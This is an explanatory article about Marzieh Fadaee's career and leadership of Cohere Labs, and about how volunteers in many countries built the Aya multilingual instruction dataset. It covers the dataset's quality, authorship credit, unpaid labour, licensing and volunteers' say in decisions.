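# Marzieh Fadaee and the open-science community of Cohere Labs

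## Who Marzieh Fadaee is and what the role at Cohere Labs involves

Marzieh Fadaee is a computer scientist who works on language technology and has headed Cohere Labs since September 2025. Cohere Labs is the research lab of Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and sells them to businesses. The lab employs its own scientists and works with far more outside researchers and volunteers. Its best-known project is Aya, for which volunteers in 119 countries wrote training examples for language models in their own languages. Fadaee was one of the senior scientists on Aya while Sara Hooker, the founding head, still led the lab.

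Aya's volunteers produced data for training chatbots to do what people ask. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing, but this alone does not make it good at following requests. Developers therefore train it further on examples that pair a request (the prompt) with a good answer (the completion), a step called instruction fine-tuning. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024), which describes the volunteers' data, gives "Write a recipe from the following list of ingredients" as an example of a prompt. The completion would be the recipe.

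Somebody has to produce these pairs, and nearly all the existing sets were in English. Alpaca, a well-known set of 52,000 examples, is entirely in English. The shortage is worst for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for a model to learn from. Singh and colleagues class Telugu as low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers in India. They add that speakers of low-resource languages often lack the computing power to build better models themselves.

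Machine translation of English examples is the cheap remedy, but it introduces errors. Singh and colleagues describe an English test prompt, "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary", in which bleak is the fish. The Spanish machine translation offered a choice between "discouraged" and "tired", so the question had no answer until a human editor restored the name of the fish. The reasoning behind Aya was that fluent speakers would avoid such mistakes and would also write about things that matter where they live.

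The term "open weights" comes up throughout the lab's work. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and they are open if anyone can download them and run the model. The licence may still restrict how people use it. One example is Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model from the lab. Vultr's *Tiny Aya Global*, a cloud provider's catalogue entry, lists its release date as 17 February 2026 and its licence as a Creative Commons one that excludes commercial use.

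### From for.ai to Cohere Labs

Cohere Labs grew out of for.ai, a research collaboration that a group of friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017, before Cohere existed. It had no shared workplace, and it let people early in their careers work with experienced researchers. Two of the founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, co-founded Cohere in 2019. The company revived the group in June 2022 as Cohere For AI, a dedicated research lab with a community around it, and renamed it Cohere Labs in April 2025. This history comes from the Cohere Labs website. *Ivan Zhang*, a short speaker biography from the Vector Institute, matches this account on the founders and describes for.ai as an independent group, unlike the lab today.

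Cohere calls the present arrangement a "hybrid lab". *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*, a report by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, explains the term as a dedicated research staff combined with support for open science projects that involve independent researchers around the world. In a job advertisement from July 2026, Cohere (2026) sought a senior research scientist for its research staff, with a doctorate or equivalent experience. The scientist would pursue an independent research agenda, publish the findings openly, work with collaborators across the world and guide new researchers. The post is full-time employment at Cohere, with health cover and six weeks of paid holiday.

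The other half is the open science community, whose members have no such contract. Cohere Labs puts its size at 4,500 members from 150 countries, but its application page, *Open Science Community*, gives "100+ countries", so these numbers are best taken as rough. Some members do research as well as attend talks. According to Cohere Labs, Jebish Purbey, who joined from Nepal, helped build two multilingual test sets for language models and co-authored the papers on them. Ram Kadiyala led a team in one of the lab's research challenges, and he and Purbey then founded their own research group within the community.

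Some community members have also joined Cohere's staff. Irem Ergün began as a community member about four years ago, according to Cohere, and the 2024 Aya dataset paper lists Ergün's affiliation as Cohere itself. Cohere selected success stories like this for its own blog, so they show that such paths exist but not how common they are.

BetaKit and Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere lands ex-Meta AI star Joelle Pineau*, both describe the lab as non-profit, as journalists usually do. The word probably describes the lab's purpose more than its legal form, since its scientists are employees of a commercial company and Cohere called it a "dedicated research arm" in the 2026 advertisement without using the word "non-profit".

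### Fadaee's career and appointment

Fadaee studied computer engineering at Sharif University and artificial intelligence at the University of Tehran, then moved to the University of Amsterdam for a doctorate in its Language Technology Lab. Christof Monz and Arianna Bisazza advised the thesis, which Fadaee defended in November 2020. Much of the doctoral work concerned machine translation, and several papers dealt with a shortage of data. A 2017 paper covers data augmentation for low-resource translation, which means making extra training examples from the few that exist. A 2018 paper covers back-translation, which creates artificial sentence pairs by translating target-language text into the source language. It proposes choosing sentences for back-translation by targeting words that are difficult for the system.

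Fadaee had spent a year at Zeta Alpha, a Dutch start-up that builds tools for finding and organising knowledge, by the time of the defence. She joined in October 2019 as a research engineer and became its research lead for natural language processing. She continued to work on data, co-authoring a multilingual version of a standard dataset for search systems and later a method that uses large language models to generate training data for search. Aya also addressed the scarcity of training data, but people wrote many of its examples, whereas Fadaee's earlier work had tried to generate them by machine.

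In January 2023, Fadaee announced a new job as a senior research scientist on Hooker's team. Fadaee's papers since then cover Aya and other topics, including how much pretraining data developers can discard, how reliable Elo ratings are for ranking chatbots, and whether training on computer code helps a model with other tasks. BetaKit, citing Fadaee's LinkedIn profile, reports that Fadaee became a staff research scientist in January 2025 and is based in Amsterdam.

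On Monday 11 August 2025, Hooker announced that she would leave Cohere the following month. Hemmadi reported that on that Thursday the company introduced Joelle Pineau as its first chief AI officer, a role that included overseeing Cohere Labs. Pineau had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research labs until May. Fadaee announced her new post on the social network Bluesky on 5 September. Hooker stayed through September to oversee applications to the lab's Scholars Program, a mentoring scheme for new researchers. She later co-founded Adaption Labs, which she runs as chief executive according to the World Economic Forum's *Sara Hooker*. Neither BetaKit nor Hemmadi gives a reason for her departure. Around the same time, Cohere was also losing its president, replacing its chief technology officer and appointing its first chief financial officer.

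Fadaee's position differs somewhat from Hooker's. Hooker was vice-president of research as well as head of the lab, while BetaKit mentions no second title for Fadaee. The lab is also now under a chief AI officer who has commercial duties. HumanX's *Joelle Pineau*, a speaker page for a conference in September 2026, credits Pineau with playing a key role in Cohere's product strategy and overseeing the lab. It is hard to tell from outside whether this has changed what the lab chooses to research. BetaKit asked Cohere what its strategy for the lab would be but had received no answer by publication.

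When announcing the appointment, Fadaee wrote that the lab is, at its core, about "advancing open science, tackling fundamental research questions, and sharing knowledge broadly". Fadaee wanted pleasure in discovery to guide the work and looked forward to writing the lab's next chapter with Pineau. The lab's official mission, "Changing where, how, and by whom breakthroughs happen", centers on who gets to do research. I don't think this difference signals a change of course, because Fadaee has also written about access to the field. A post by Fadaee about the Scholars Program said that "Entry points matter" and that breaking into AI research is harder than ever.

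A copy of Fadaee's Bluesky profile from February 2026 gives the title "Head of Cohere Labs". The most recent dated evidence of Fadaee's work at Cohere Labs is a September 2026 paper, *Building Multilingual Bridges*, in which Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reason in the language of the user's question, whereas most models switch to English. The paper lists Fadaee with a Cohere Labs affiliation, as one of two principal senior advisors and as a corresponding author, but gives no job title. No report of a successor had appeared by early December 2026, so Fadaee most likely still holds the post. Fadaee's personal website is out of date and still shows the job title from 2023.

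### Who did what in Aya

Aya yielded a dataset and a model, with a paper for each, and the lab released both in February 2024. In machine learning, the first names on a paper usually belong to the people who did most of the hands-on work, and the last names to those who supervised it. The dataset paper has 33 authors. Shivalika Singh comes first, Fadaee second to last and Hooker last. The three of them are also the corresponding authors, the people who answer for the paper when readers have questions. (Hakimeh Fadaei, further up the list, is a different person.)

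Only four of the 33 authors were on the lab's own staff: Julia Kreutzer, Ahmet Üstün, Fadaee and Hooker. Fourteen, including Singh, listed the lab's community as their affiliation. Six worked elsewhere in Cohere and nine at other institutions, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the University of Toronto. The dataset was therefore largely the work of people the lab did not employ, with Fadaee among the few staff scientists in the supervising positions.

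The author order is somewhat different on the model paper, where Üstün comes first of seventeen and the last three are Fadaee, Kreutzer and Hooker, according to the citation in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026). The paper appeared at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main conference in the field, and Fadaee recorded that it won a best paper award there. It is fair to call Fadaee a co-author of a prize-winning paper, but describing Aya as Fadaee's model would take too much credit from Üstün and from Hooker, who led the lab at the time and is listed last on both papers.

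Fadaee's place in the author order changed after the appointment. On the technical report for Tiny Aya, the model family from February 2026, Fadaee is the last of 26 authors, according to the citation in *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026). Pineau, Hooker and Cohere's co-founders Gomez and Zhang are listed earlier, as is Madeline Smith, the lab's community lead, who is not an author of either of the original Aya papers.

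Singh and colleagues' appendices show that the week-to-week work with volunteers was done mostly by other volunteers. Six Regional Leads, who had volunteered for the job, chose the Language Ambassadors and helped them find and keep contributors. The Language Ambassadors, 84 of them over the course of the project, were native speakers who each took a leading role for one language. They looked for problems in its data and held working sessions with the people writing examples. The appendices on roles and meetings don't name the people who held these jobs, and they don't mention Fadaee or Hooker.

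Fadaee's public appearances from the period also concern the research. Fadaee's 2024 list in *Talks* includes "Multilingual language models: Benefits and Barriers" and "Building the Next Generation of Multilingual Models", and none of its titles is about organising volunteers. Titles are weak evidence, since a talk can cover much more than its title suggests. No source shows Fadaee running the volunteers day to day, though a senior scientist on a project like this may well have sat in on its open monthly meetings. The author lists do indicate that Fadaee helped supervise the research and shared responsibility for the dataset paper with Singh and Hooker.

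## How volunteers built the Aya data

The lab launched Aya in January 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere for AI launches open source LLM for 101 languages*. Volunteers wrote the data between June and December of that year. The organisers used the Aya website to invite people fluent in a language other than English to write examples and review other people's. Volunteers worked on the Aya Annotation Platform, a web tool the team designed for people with no background in AI.

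### From sign-up to a released example

At first, volunteers could sign up only with an account on Discord, a group chat service. Discord was inaccessible or little used in some countries, so the team added Google accounts as a second option. Singh and colleagues report that registrations then jumped in several new countries. New users gave their country, age range and gender, and chose the languages they could work in. The platform ran on phones as well as computers, and 46% of users reached it through a mobile browser.

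The organisers started from the 101 languages covered by mT5, an existing multilingual model. Some of these languages never received enough contributions. Wolof was not on the list, but its speakers contributed so much that the team included it.

The platform offered three linked tasks. In the first, volunteers wrote a prompt and completion from scratch. The organisers wanted examples that reflected the writer's own culture and region, and they banned text produced by other language models. One Malay prompt is a question about what nasi lemak is, and the completion describes the rice dish cooked in coconut milk. A Persian prompt is about the number of nests in the pigeon tower at Meybod, and the answer is four thousand. The Telugu Language Ambassador told a Toronto newspaper that the group had included as many Sathakams as it could find. Telugu speakers learn these traditional poems at school,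 but chatbots could give little information about them.

In the second task, re-annotation, volunteers rated an existing prompt and completion with a thumbs up or down and edited the pair if it fell short. The team had loaded about a million machine-translated pairs into the platform for volunteers to re-annotate, partly to show newcomers what a pair should look like. But of the 65,270 edits in the final dataset, 43,641 improved new examples written by other Aya volunteers, and only 7,757 improved machine translations. The rest improved examples that came from older instruction datasets or were made with templates.

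The third task was to rate the edits. A reviewer saw the old and new versions side by side, with the editor's name, and gave a score from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better). Reviewers who gave a score below 5 could edit the pair again.

The team then used two rules to decide what to release. They kept an edit only if its Levenshtein distance, added up over the prompt and the completion, was at least 5. This distance counts the single characters that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another, so adding a short word could be enough but fixing one wrong letter would not. They also required at least 50 contributions for each language, which Singh and colleagues describe as a compromise between quality and the small number of volunteers that some languages had.

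The resulting dataset has 204,114 pairs in 65 languages, of which 138,844 are new examples and the rest are edits. The team released every new example in the qualifying languages, including those that someone later improved. Up to 43,641 entries are therefore revised versions of other entries, so the dataset contains fewer separate questions than pairs.

### Working across time zones

Most discussion was in writing on a Discord server, so people did not have to be online at the same time. The server had separate channels for each region and language. The organisers also used WhatsApp, Facebook, LinkedIn and X to reach new volunteers, depending on what people in a region preferred.

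A weekly introduction for newcomers covered the reasons for the project, the platform and some good and bad examples. It ended with a challenge in which everyone submitted a few examples on the spot. People who could not attend because of their time zone got a similar introduction from their Language Ambassador in the weekly or fortnightly working sessions for their language. Regional Leads met with each other every two weeks and with the Language Ambassadors every week. Anyone could give feedback at a monthly technical update, and the organisers recorded the open monthly meetings for those who missed them.

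Power cuts ended video calls early for some volunteers. A group of 35 Burmese speakers started strongly but withdrew as civil war spread in Myanmar, and the Armenian Language Ambassador left because of the conflict in Armenia.

### Points and the Aya Score

To keep volunteers contributing, the platform had a leaderboard with daily, weekly and overall rankings, and an automated Discord message named each day's ten highest scorers. A new example earned 2 points. A re-annotation earned up to 3, with one point each for rating the pair, editing the prompt and editing the completion. A full re-annotation therefore earned more than a new example, although writing from scratch is arguably harder. Points did not depend on quality.

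Halfway through the project, the team introduced the Aya Score to deal with this. In their main text, Singh and colleagues describe it as an average of the ratings a volunteer received from others. The formula in their appendix also depends on how much the volunteer produced:

Aya Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ ÷ T) × C

Here E is the number of pairs the volunteer edited and Q is the average rating of those edits on the 1-to-5 scale. C is the number of new examples the volunteer wrote, T is how many of them received a thumbs up or down, and T₊ is how many received a thumbs up.

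Suppose a volunteer wrote ten new examples, of which reviewers approved eight, and made ten edits with an average rating of 4.2. The edits contribute 1.2 × 10 = 12 and the new examples 0.8 × 10 = 8, for a score of 20. If the edits had averaged 3, which means no noticeable difference, they would have contributed nothing. Volunteers can still make up for a lower approval rate by writing more examples. Someone with 100 new examples and 50% approval scores 50, more than the 40 scored by someone with 40 examples and full approval.

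After the score was introduced, volunteers submitted more and their completions became much longer. Singh and colleagues credit the score. It may well have helped, but a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that, because the organisers were also urging volunteers to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and people joined and left throughout. The mix of languages could also have affected the average length. Japanese completions were on average 31% shorter than their prompts, while Urdu completions were more than 13 times as long as theirs, so a month with more Urdu submissions would raise the average even if nobody changed how they wrote.

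Longer completions are also not necessarily better. The correlation between an example's length and its approval rate was 0.27, so length accounts for only about 7% of the variation in approval. This weak correlation is hard to interpret because reviewers had instructions to look for full sentences of reasonable length.

### How many people took part

The platform had 2,997 registered users in 119 countries. Between them, they registered for 134 languages, including dialects. More than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35, and 68% were men. India had the most users, with 346, while Afghanistan, Bulgaria, Kuwait and Tajikistan had one each. Volunteers contributed on an average of about five days, usually soon after joining, and many made only one or two contributions.

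The lab has often described this group as more than 3,000 researchers. Its slide deck *The Aya Movement at a glance*, published under the lab's old name, Cohere For AI, refers to "over 3,000 independent researchers across 119 countries", and a 2026 copy of a Cohere web page still has "3,000+ researchers". This description is too generous because the organisers deliberately recruited people who were not researchers, and the count includes registered users who may not have contributed.

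The dataset paper allows a rough estimate of the active group. It gives a mean of 24.75 annotators per language, and 24.75 × 65 is about 1,609. The true number of people is probably lower, because anyone who worked in two languages counts twice. (Of the 130 people who wrote in English, 95 did so as a second language.)

The paper's own data card, a standard summary sheet for a dataset, instead lists 2,007 contributors from 110 countries. This may be a misprint for 2,997, since the companion paper, *Aya Model* (2024), gives 2,997 participants from 110 countries. It could also be a real count that includes people who only rated examples or helped in other ways. The file of annotator demographics that Cohere For AI released with the dataset has 1,456 rows, which fits the lower estimate. My best guess is that about 1,500 people wrote or edited the released examples, roughly half the number in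 the lab's publicity. That is still a very large group for a volunteer project.

Participation also varied by region. Asian languages accounted for 58.8% of contributions and African languages for 27.4%. Europe, Latin America and all other regions together made up the remaining 13.8%, even though Europe had 42 of the 101 languages on the original list, more than any other region. Singh and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how much time they can spare or in how poorly they think technology serves their language. Local organising could be another reason, since all nine partner groups named in the lab's slide deck are in Asia or Africa. These groups, which include student clubs in India and a computer science faculty in Malaysia, held events, provided resources or publicised the project.

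### A small part of a large collection

The lab released the volunteers' work, the Aya Dataset, together with the Aya Collection, and the two are easy to confuse. The collection has about 513.6 million examples, and the dataset's 204,114 pairs amount to 0.04% of that.

Templates and machine translation produced nearly all the rest. A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from an existing dataset. For example, volunteers wrote several Telugu ways of asking how to cook a dish, and a program combined them with a list of dishes and recipes. One sentence from a volunteer could yield thousands of examples this way.

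The translated part came from 19 datasets, which the team translated into 101 languages with a model called NLLB. The quality is uneven, and the team discarded the output for Standard Arabic in Latin script and Minangkabau in Arabic script because of serious errors. For a separate test set, professional editors checked 200 machine-translated prompts in each of six languages. They changed 41% of the Arabic prompts and 86.5% of the Russian ones, though many edits in other languages were small. The collection is broad, but anyone who wants text that a speaker wrote or corrected needs the Aya Dataset.

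### Uneven contributions and peer review

The quality of the Aya Dataset depends heavily on the language. Malagasy has 14,597 examples, the most of any language, and Kurdish has 79. In each of 12 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples, including Zulu and Sindhi, which had one writer each.

With so few writers, one person's habits or interests can shape everything a model learns about a language from the dataset. Singh and colleagues note that the French data, for example, might cover the food and history of France in detail but include little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. They also note that the Malay data include none of the regional dialects spoken in some Malaysian states.

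Large contributions were not always good. One volunteer submitted 3,684 entries in English, Somali and Standard Arabic that did not follow the format. The volunteer had used a piece of text as the prompt and its continuation as the completion, without an instruction telling the model what to do. Adding an instruction such as "complete this text" would have fixed the problem, but apparently nobody managed to explain this to the volunteer in time.

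The organisers used peer review to address such problems, and there is some evidence that the volunteers' writing was good. Raters gave new Aya examples a thumbs up about 81% of the time, compared with about 50% for xP3, an earlier multilingual instruction dataset. However, the raters were Aya volunteers, so they may have judged their own community's work more generously.

A bigger weakness is that bad ratings did not keep an example out. The team released all new examples in every language that reached 50 contributions, so reviewers could add a better version but could not remove the poor one. Users who want only good examples must filter the data themselves.

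Peer review also requires more than one contributor in each language. In Zulu and Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing, so no second speaker corrected anything. Others may have left ratings, but if nobody did, the part of the Aya Score for new examples would require dividing by zero. I think the organisers' defence is reasonable for languages like Tamil, Nepali and Hindi, where the work was spread more evenly, but weak for the dozen languages with a handful of writers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that individual annotators have disproportionate influence in some languages and that there is "no guarantee that every entry was audited".

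The platform had other gaps. Volunteers could not correct an example filed under the wrong language, and they had no button for reporting offensive text. The organisers received no reports of hateful or toxic material, but some may have gone unreported for this reason.

An independent audit could settle some of these questions. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), a study of multilingual text collected automatically from the web, is a good model. Its annotators checked up to about 100 sentences per language and marked those that were in the wrong language, were not language at all or, in translation data, were wrongly translated. A native English speaker could check 100 well-formed sentences in under two minutes, while a rater who didn't know the language sometimes needed two hours. Aya's examples are longer and reviewers would also have to check facts, but users would learn a lot from a few hours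 of review by an outside speaker of Zulu or Sindhi. The team checked samples after collection, according to the data card, which doesn't give error rates for each language.

Corrections and additions since the release have been limited. In its slide deck, the lab promised new data every year or after every 20,000 new contributions, whichever came first. An October 2025 copy of the file history for Singh and colleagues' dataset shows no changes to the data files in more than a year. The last change to the examples corrected the names of languages. An earlier copy shows that Fadaee edited the dataset's description page in about June 2024. She had presented the results of Aya in a keynote that March, according to Slator's *How Cohere Built Its Multilingual Generative AI Model Aya*.

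### Cultural knowledge and *The Culture Funnel*

One later study of the data comes from Cohere Labs, with Fadaee as last author and one of two principal senior advisors. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) examined how much cultural content the data for each training stage contains. They used Command A, a Cohere language model, to tag 5.6 million examples from ten datasets. A tag could mark knowledge about a culture, its social norms, its preferences or biases about it, or just a mention of something like a food or holiday.

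| Dataset | Use in training | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining on web text | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction fine-tuning | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Training on ratings of answers | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in step-by-step reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction fine-tuning | 68% |

The "funnel" in the title is the drop from the first row to the next three. Sahu and colleagues attribute it mainly to subject matter, since later training concentrates on mathematics, code and science. Nearly 90% of the reasoning data is mathematics. They also found that adding more languages to a dataset makes it cover more places but does not raise the share of cultural content. That share depends more on how people gathered the data, and Aya is their main example of a dataset with both many languages and a high share.

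This is encouraging for the volunteer approach, but the numbers are rough. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, and the model's agreement with them ranged from fair in Hindi to barely better than chance in Traditional Chinese. The cultural tag is also broad enough to include one of the paper's examples, a request to translate the phrase "FINAL CONFRONTATION BETWEEN THE KNIGHT AND CRESCENT KING" into Brazilian Portuguese.

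The model also read whole documents from the web but only the prompts from the later datasets. A long document is more likely to mention something cultural, so the drop after pretraining is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The comparison between Aya and Dolci Instruct is fairer because the model read only prompts in both. I think the gap of 68% to 12% is too large to be explained by noisy tags. For Aya, though, the team tagged only new examples, about 134,000 of them, and the tags do not indicate whether the answers are correct.

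Sahu and colleagues also tested whether cultural data improves a model. They trained Tiny Aya Global further on the 15% of a translated version of Dolci Instruct that had cultural tags. Its accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points on a test of social norms and fell by 5 on a mathematics test. They got better results by training the base version of the model on the whole dataset, with the tags added to the text as labels. Compared with the same training without labels, this raised accuracy by 8 points on the social norms test and by 6 on a test of bias, but lowered it by 1 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge.

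After the first result, the researchers suggested that data people create or select for its cultural content may work better than data filtered from a general dataset. The Aya Dataset would be an obvious candidate, but the researchers did not train a model on it in these experiments, so the paper does not show how much the volunteers' cultural knowledge helps a model.

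## Credit, pay and control for the volunteers

The volunteers who wrote about their cultures for the Aya Dataset received no wages. The most active got public thanks and gifts, and some who helped organise the project became authors of the dataset paper.

### Thanks and gifts

In Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide*, the organisers asked ambassadors to watch the leaderboard and thank people by name, even those with only a few contributions. They also suggested setting challenges, such as asking someone with 332 contributions to reach 500 by the end of the following week.

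Volunteers earned a certificate and specially designed Aya clothing at thresholds of 500, 1,000 and 5,000, with a different package at each level. Singh and colleagues count these thresholds in contributions, but Cohere For AI's slide deck lists them in points. If points were used, 250 new examples at two points each were enough for the first package.

Some gifts never arrived because, as Singh and colleagues report, Canada Post, DHL and FedEx could not deliver to Somalia or Yemen. Sending a single T-shirt to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars, which the organisers considered too expensive. In some other countries the post worked only a few days a month because of war. The slide deck shows a Somali flag next to three of the 24 people who earned at least 5,000 points, so some of the hardest-working volunteers may have received nothing in the post.

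### Who became an author

The dataset paper has 33 authors, for a project with 2,997 registered users. Singh and colleagues give no rule for authorship, but the practice is fairly clear from Cohere For AI's slide deck, which names a "core team" of 42 people who handled technical work, such as building the annotation platform, or coordinated contributions from a region. The team includes 31 of the 33 authors. Another seven members co-wrote the companion paper on the Aya model. Only four, including Madeline Smith, the lab's community lead, are on neither paper.

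Writing data was a much less reliable route to authorship. Only four of the 24 people with at least 5,000 points are authors on the dataset paper, and all four were also Language Ambassadors. Two others are on the model paper. Moses Oyeleye, who has the most points, is on neither. The objection that authorship rewarded organisers more than data writers is therefore factually correct, although many organisers, including the first author, Singh, were also volunteers.

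It is harder to say whether this was unfair. Authors are normally responsible for a paper's claims, and someone who wrote thousands of examples may have had no part in the analysis or the text. But Singh and colleagues themselves complain that research undervalues creating datasets and the people who do it. Making everyone with 5,000 points an author would have added 20 names, for a total of 53, which is manageable for a project of this size.

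The risk is that points reward volume. The volunteer who submitted 3,684 badly formatted entries would have qualified if they were all new examples. A quality check could have helped, since 21 of the 24 top scorers are also on the lab's list of "quality champions", which is based on the Aya Score. But that score also depends partly on volume, so the organisers would still have needed to look at the work itself.

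Other projects have credited volunteers differently. Masakhane, a grassroots network for African language technology, put the symbol ∀ ("for all") first in the author list of a 2020 paper on machine translation, to stand for its whole community. BigScience, the open project behind the language model BLOOM, had over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). Its BLOOM paper lists several hundred authors. SEACrowd, which gathers datasets for South-East Asian languages, published a points scale and offered co-authorship to anyone who earned enough points. That would have suited Aya, which already had a points system. A collective name is simpler but less useful to a young researcher who needs publications.

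The lab has named more people than it has made authors. The slide deck lists about 170 contributors with at least 500 points, about one in nine of the roughly 1,500 people who probably wrote or edited the released examples. People with fewer points appear only in the totals, unless they had another role. The list of Language Ambassadors has 61 names, although the project had 84 ambassadors over its lifetime. Some people may have preferred to stay anonymous. Fadaee is listed in the core team and the team that handled the public release, but not among the contributors with at least 500 points, while Hooker is on all three lists.

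When the model paper won its award, Cohere For AI congratulated "all the authors and Aya collaborators worldwide" in its *C4AI Newsletter September 2024* (2024). It was kind to include the collaborators, but only the authors can list the award on their CVs.

Community members have also become authors on later projects, as Jebish Purbey did with two multilingual test sets. A summary of Cohere Labs' *How a Community Effort is Teaching AI to See Africa's Richness* mentions the test sets INCLUDE and Kaleidoscope, and AfriAya, a community project that aims to expand to 25 African languages. Cohere Labs does not explain who qualifies as an author on the page where it invites people to collaborate on its research. For Expedition Aya, a six-week research challenge, it promised participants credits for running AI models, gifts for teams that finished and prizes for the best projects. A published authorship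 rule would be at least as useful as these rewards to people deciding whether to volunteer.

### Unpaid work for a company's lab

Cohere was worth $5.5 billion in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), yet its lab relied on free labour. The lab did pay some of the people who worked on Aya's data. Singh and colleagues report that the professional editors who corrected machine-translated test prompts earned 30 Canadian dollars an hour, Cohere's standard rate for complex annotation. Volunteers who corrected machine translations on the Aya platform did very similar work without pay. The paid editors worked in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish, which the paper classes as high-resource, and none of this money went to speakers of the low-resource languages that were the main reason for the project.

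Cohere could probably have afforded to pay everyone. If each of the 204,114 pairs took five minutes, which is a guess, the volunteers gave about 17,000 hours, which would cost about 510,000 Canadian dollars at the editors' rate. That sum leaves out reviewing, meetings, recruitment and the trouble of sending small payments to 119 countries. Payment might have attracted people who would paste in text from a chatbot, but it might also have brought in fluent speakers who could not afford to work for free.

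On Aya's recruitment page, the organisers told volunteers that Cohere For AI led the project and supplied the computing power. They called Cohere For AI a research lab but did not mention that it belonged to a company selling language models. The paper's data card gives the publisher's industry type as "Not-for-profit - Tech". One volunteer, a Language Ambassador for Sinhala, described the lab in *An inspiring open science journey to remember* (2024) as "a non-profit driven by researchers all over the world". Anybody could have guessed the connection to the company from the lab's name, but some volunteers may have thought they were giving their time to something closer to a charity.

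The organisers mainly reply that people joined for the sake of their languages. Singh and colleagues write that the volunteers were motivated by "ideals of community, identity, and social justice" and not money. They support this with anecdotes. More than one contributor wrote examples with their grandparents, and the Malagasy ambassador was planning hackathons for 2024 where people would use the dataset to build speech-to-text apps for Malagasy speakers who cannot read. These are good reasons to take part, but they come from the organisers, who present no survey of volunteers.

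The Sinhala ambassador wrote a blog post about volunteering. The ambassador had built Sinhala transliteration apps at school, missed volunteering after university and signed up despite having little time. Knowing the language seemed to be the only requirement. The first Sinhala examples on the platform were machine translations that mostly made no sense, so the group began by fixing them. By the end of September 2023, the group was falling behind its target of 5,000 edits and 4,000 new examples, but it recruited more people and passed the target by the end of the year. Someone then made a one-inch-square chip with the Sinhala contributors' names on it. The ambassador does not mention pay in the post.

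This supports the organisers' account, but the writer was not a typical volunteer. The only Sinhala ambassador in the slide deck is Ramith Hettiarachchi, who is also an author of the dataset paper and probably wrote the post. A 2023 article by Joe Castaldo in a Toronto newspaper, which Singh and colleagues quote, has a similar problem. The quotation about Telugu poems comes from the Telugu ambassador, and the only person with that role in the deck is Surya Krishna Guthikonda, another author. Both accounts are believable, but people who left early or wrote 50 examples without reward might describe the project differently. Good motives also don't settle whether volunteers should be paid, since people can care about their language and still need the money.

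### A licence that lets anyone profit

The lab gave the data away, which is the strongest answer to the charge of exploitation. It released the Aya Dataset under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone copy the data, change it and sell products built with it, as long as they include the licence and keep its notices when they pass the data on. A start-up in Madagascar therefore has the same rights to the Malagasy examples as Cohere does. Some comparable datasets are more restrictive. Singh and colleagues list Alpaca, for example, as closed to commercial use.

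Everyone has the same rights to the data, but Cohere and its competitors can benefit more because they have the computers and engineers to train commercial models on it. They don't need permission from the people who wrote it. The licence is irrevocable, so contributors cannot later exclude a particular company, claim a share of its income or withdraw the data in their language from commercial use. The lab has kept more control over some of its own work, such as Tiny Aya Global, which others may not use commercially.

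The organisers promised from the start to release all of Aya's models, training data and software as open source, in a June 2023 post that they repeated on the project's recruitment page. People who joined after that could know that the data would be public, but a teacher or student with no software background may not have realised that "open source" allows a company to sell the result.

Other licences are meant to return something to the speakers. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, written with African language data in mind, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users in rich ones, who may have to share benefits with the community that supplied the data. A licence like this is harder to enforce, and it would put off some of the researchers Aya hoped to attract. It also requires somebody to speak for the community, which is difficult even for one language, and Aya had 65.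 Apache 2.0 was a sensible way to get people to use the data, but it left the volunteers with no bargaining power.

### A say in decisions

Some critics argue that participation means little if participants cannot influence decisions. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues warn that organisations can co-opt participatory projects, and they ask who should benefit most. In a 2022 paper on local languages, Steven Bird questions the habit of treating every small language as a "low-resource" one that has to catch up with English. Many such languages have a different role in their speakers' lives, so they may need different technology.

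Both papers appeared before Aya began and concern language technology or participatory AI in general. Singh and colleagues cite the first to support calling Aya participatory. They cite the second only for the point that sorting languages by their resources is imperfect, and do not discuss Bird's wider argument.

Volunteers influenced what went into the data. Partway through the project, Regional Leads could select native speakers as Language Ambassadors, who helped choose data sources for their languages. Contributors debated how they wanted their languages to appear in the dataset and challenged the coordinators' assumptions about what counted as a language and what counted as a dialect. The six Regional Leads had to come from the regions they led, but the lab offered the role only to people already active in its projects or in other open science work.

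The ambassadors had less control over the aims. Aya's organisers set contribution goals for each language in the guide for ambassadors. They gave advice on publicity, events and weekly targets, but left the ambassadors to work out how to reach the goals. Singh and colleagues call the approach "decentralized and democratic", but they describe no vote or elected body that would have let volunteers change the licence, the release rules or the choice of authors. The third objection therefore seems about half right, because volunteers had a real say in what the data for their language contained but no visible say in what happened to it afterwards.

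Aya involved outsiders earlier than most projects do. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, which ranged from grassroots groups to large technology companies in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. They found that a small, selected group usually does the early work and more people join after release. Control ranged from companies that ran everything centrally to decentralised volunteer groups. Aya falls in between, since a company's lab led it but the public wrote training data before the model existed.

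The developers' motives included widening access to AI, supporting open science and getting more languages represented, much like those the organisers report for Aya. But the study averages little more than one interview per project, all with developers, so it cannot show what people who write data think of these arrangements. Linåker and colleagues also cite earlier research on open-source software in which motives varied between paid and unpaid contributors and between regions, so a single explanation for volunteers in 119 countries is likely to be too simple.

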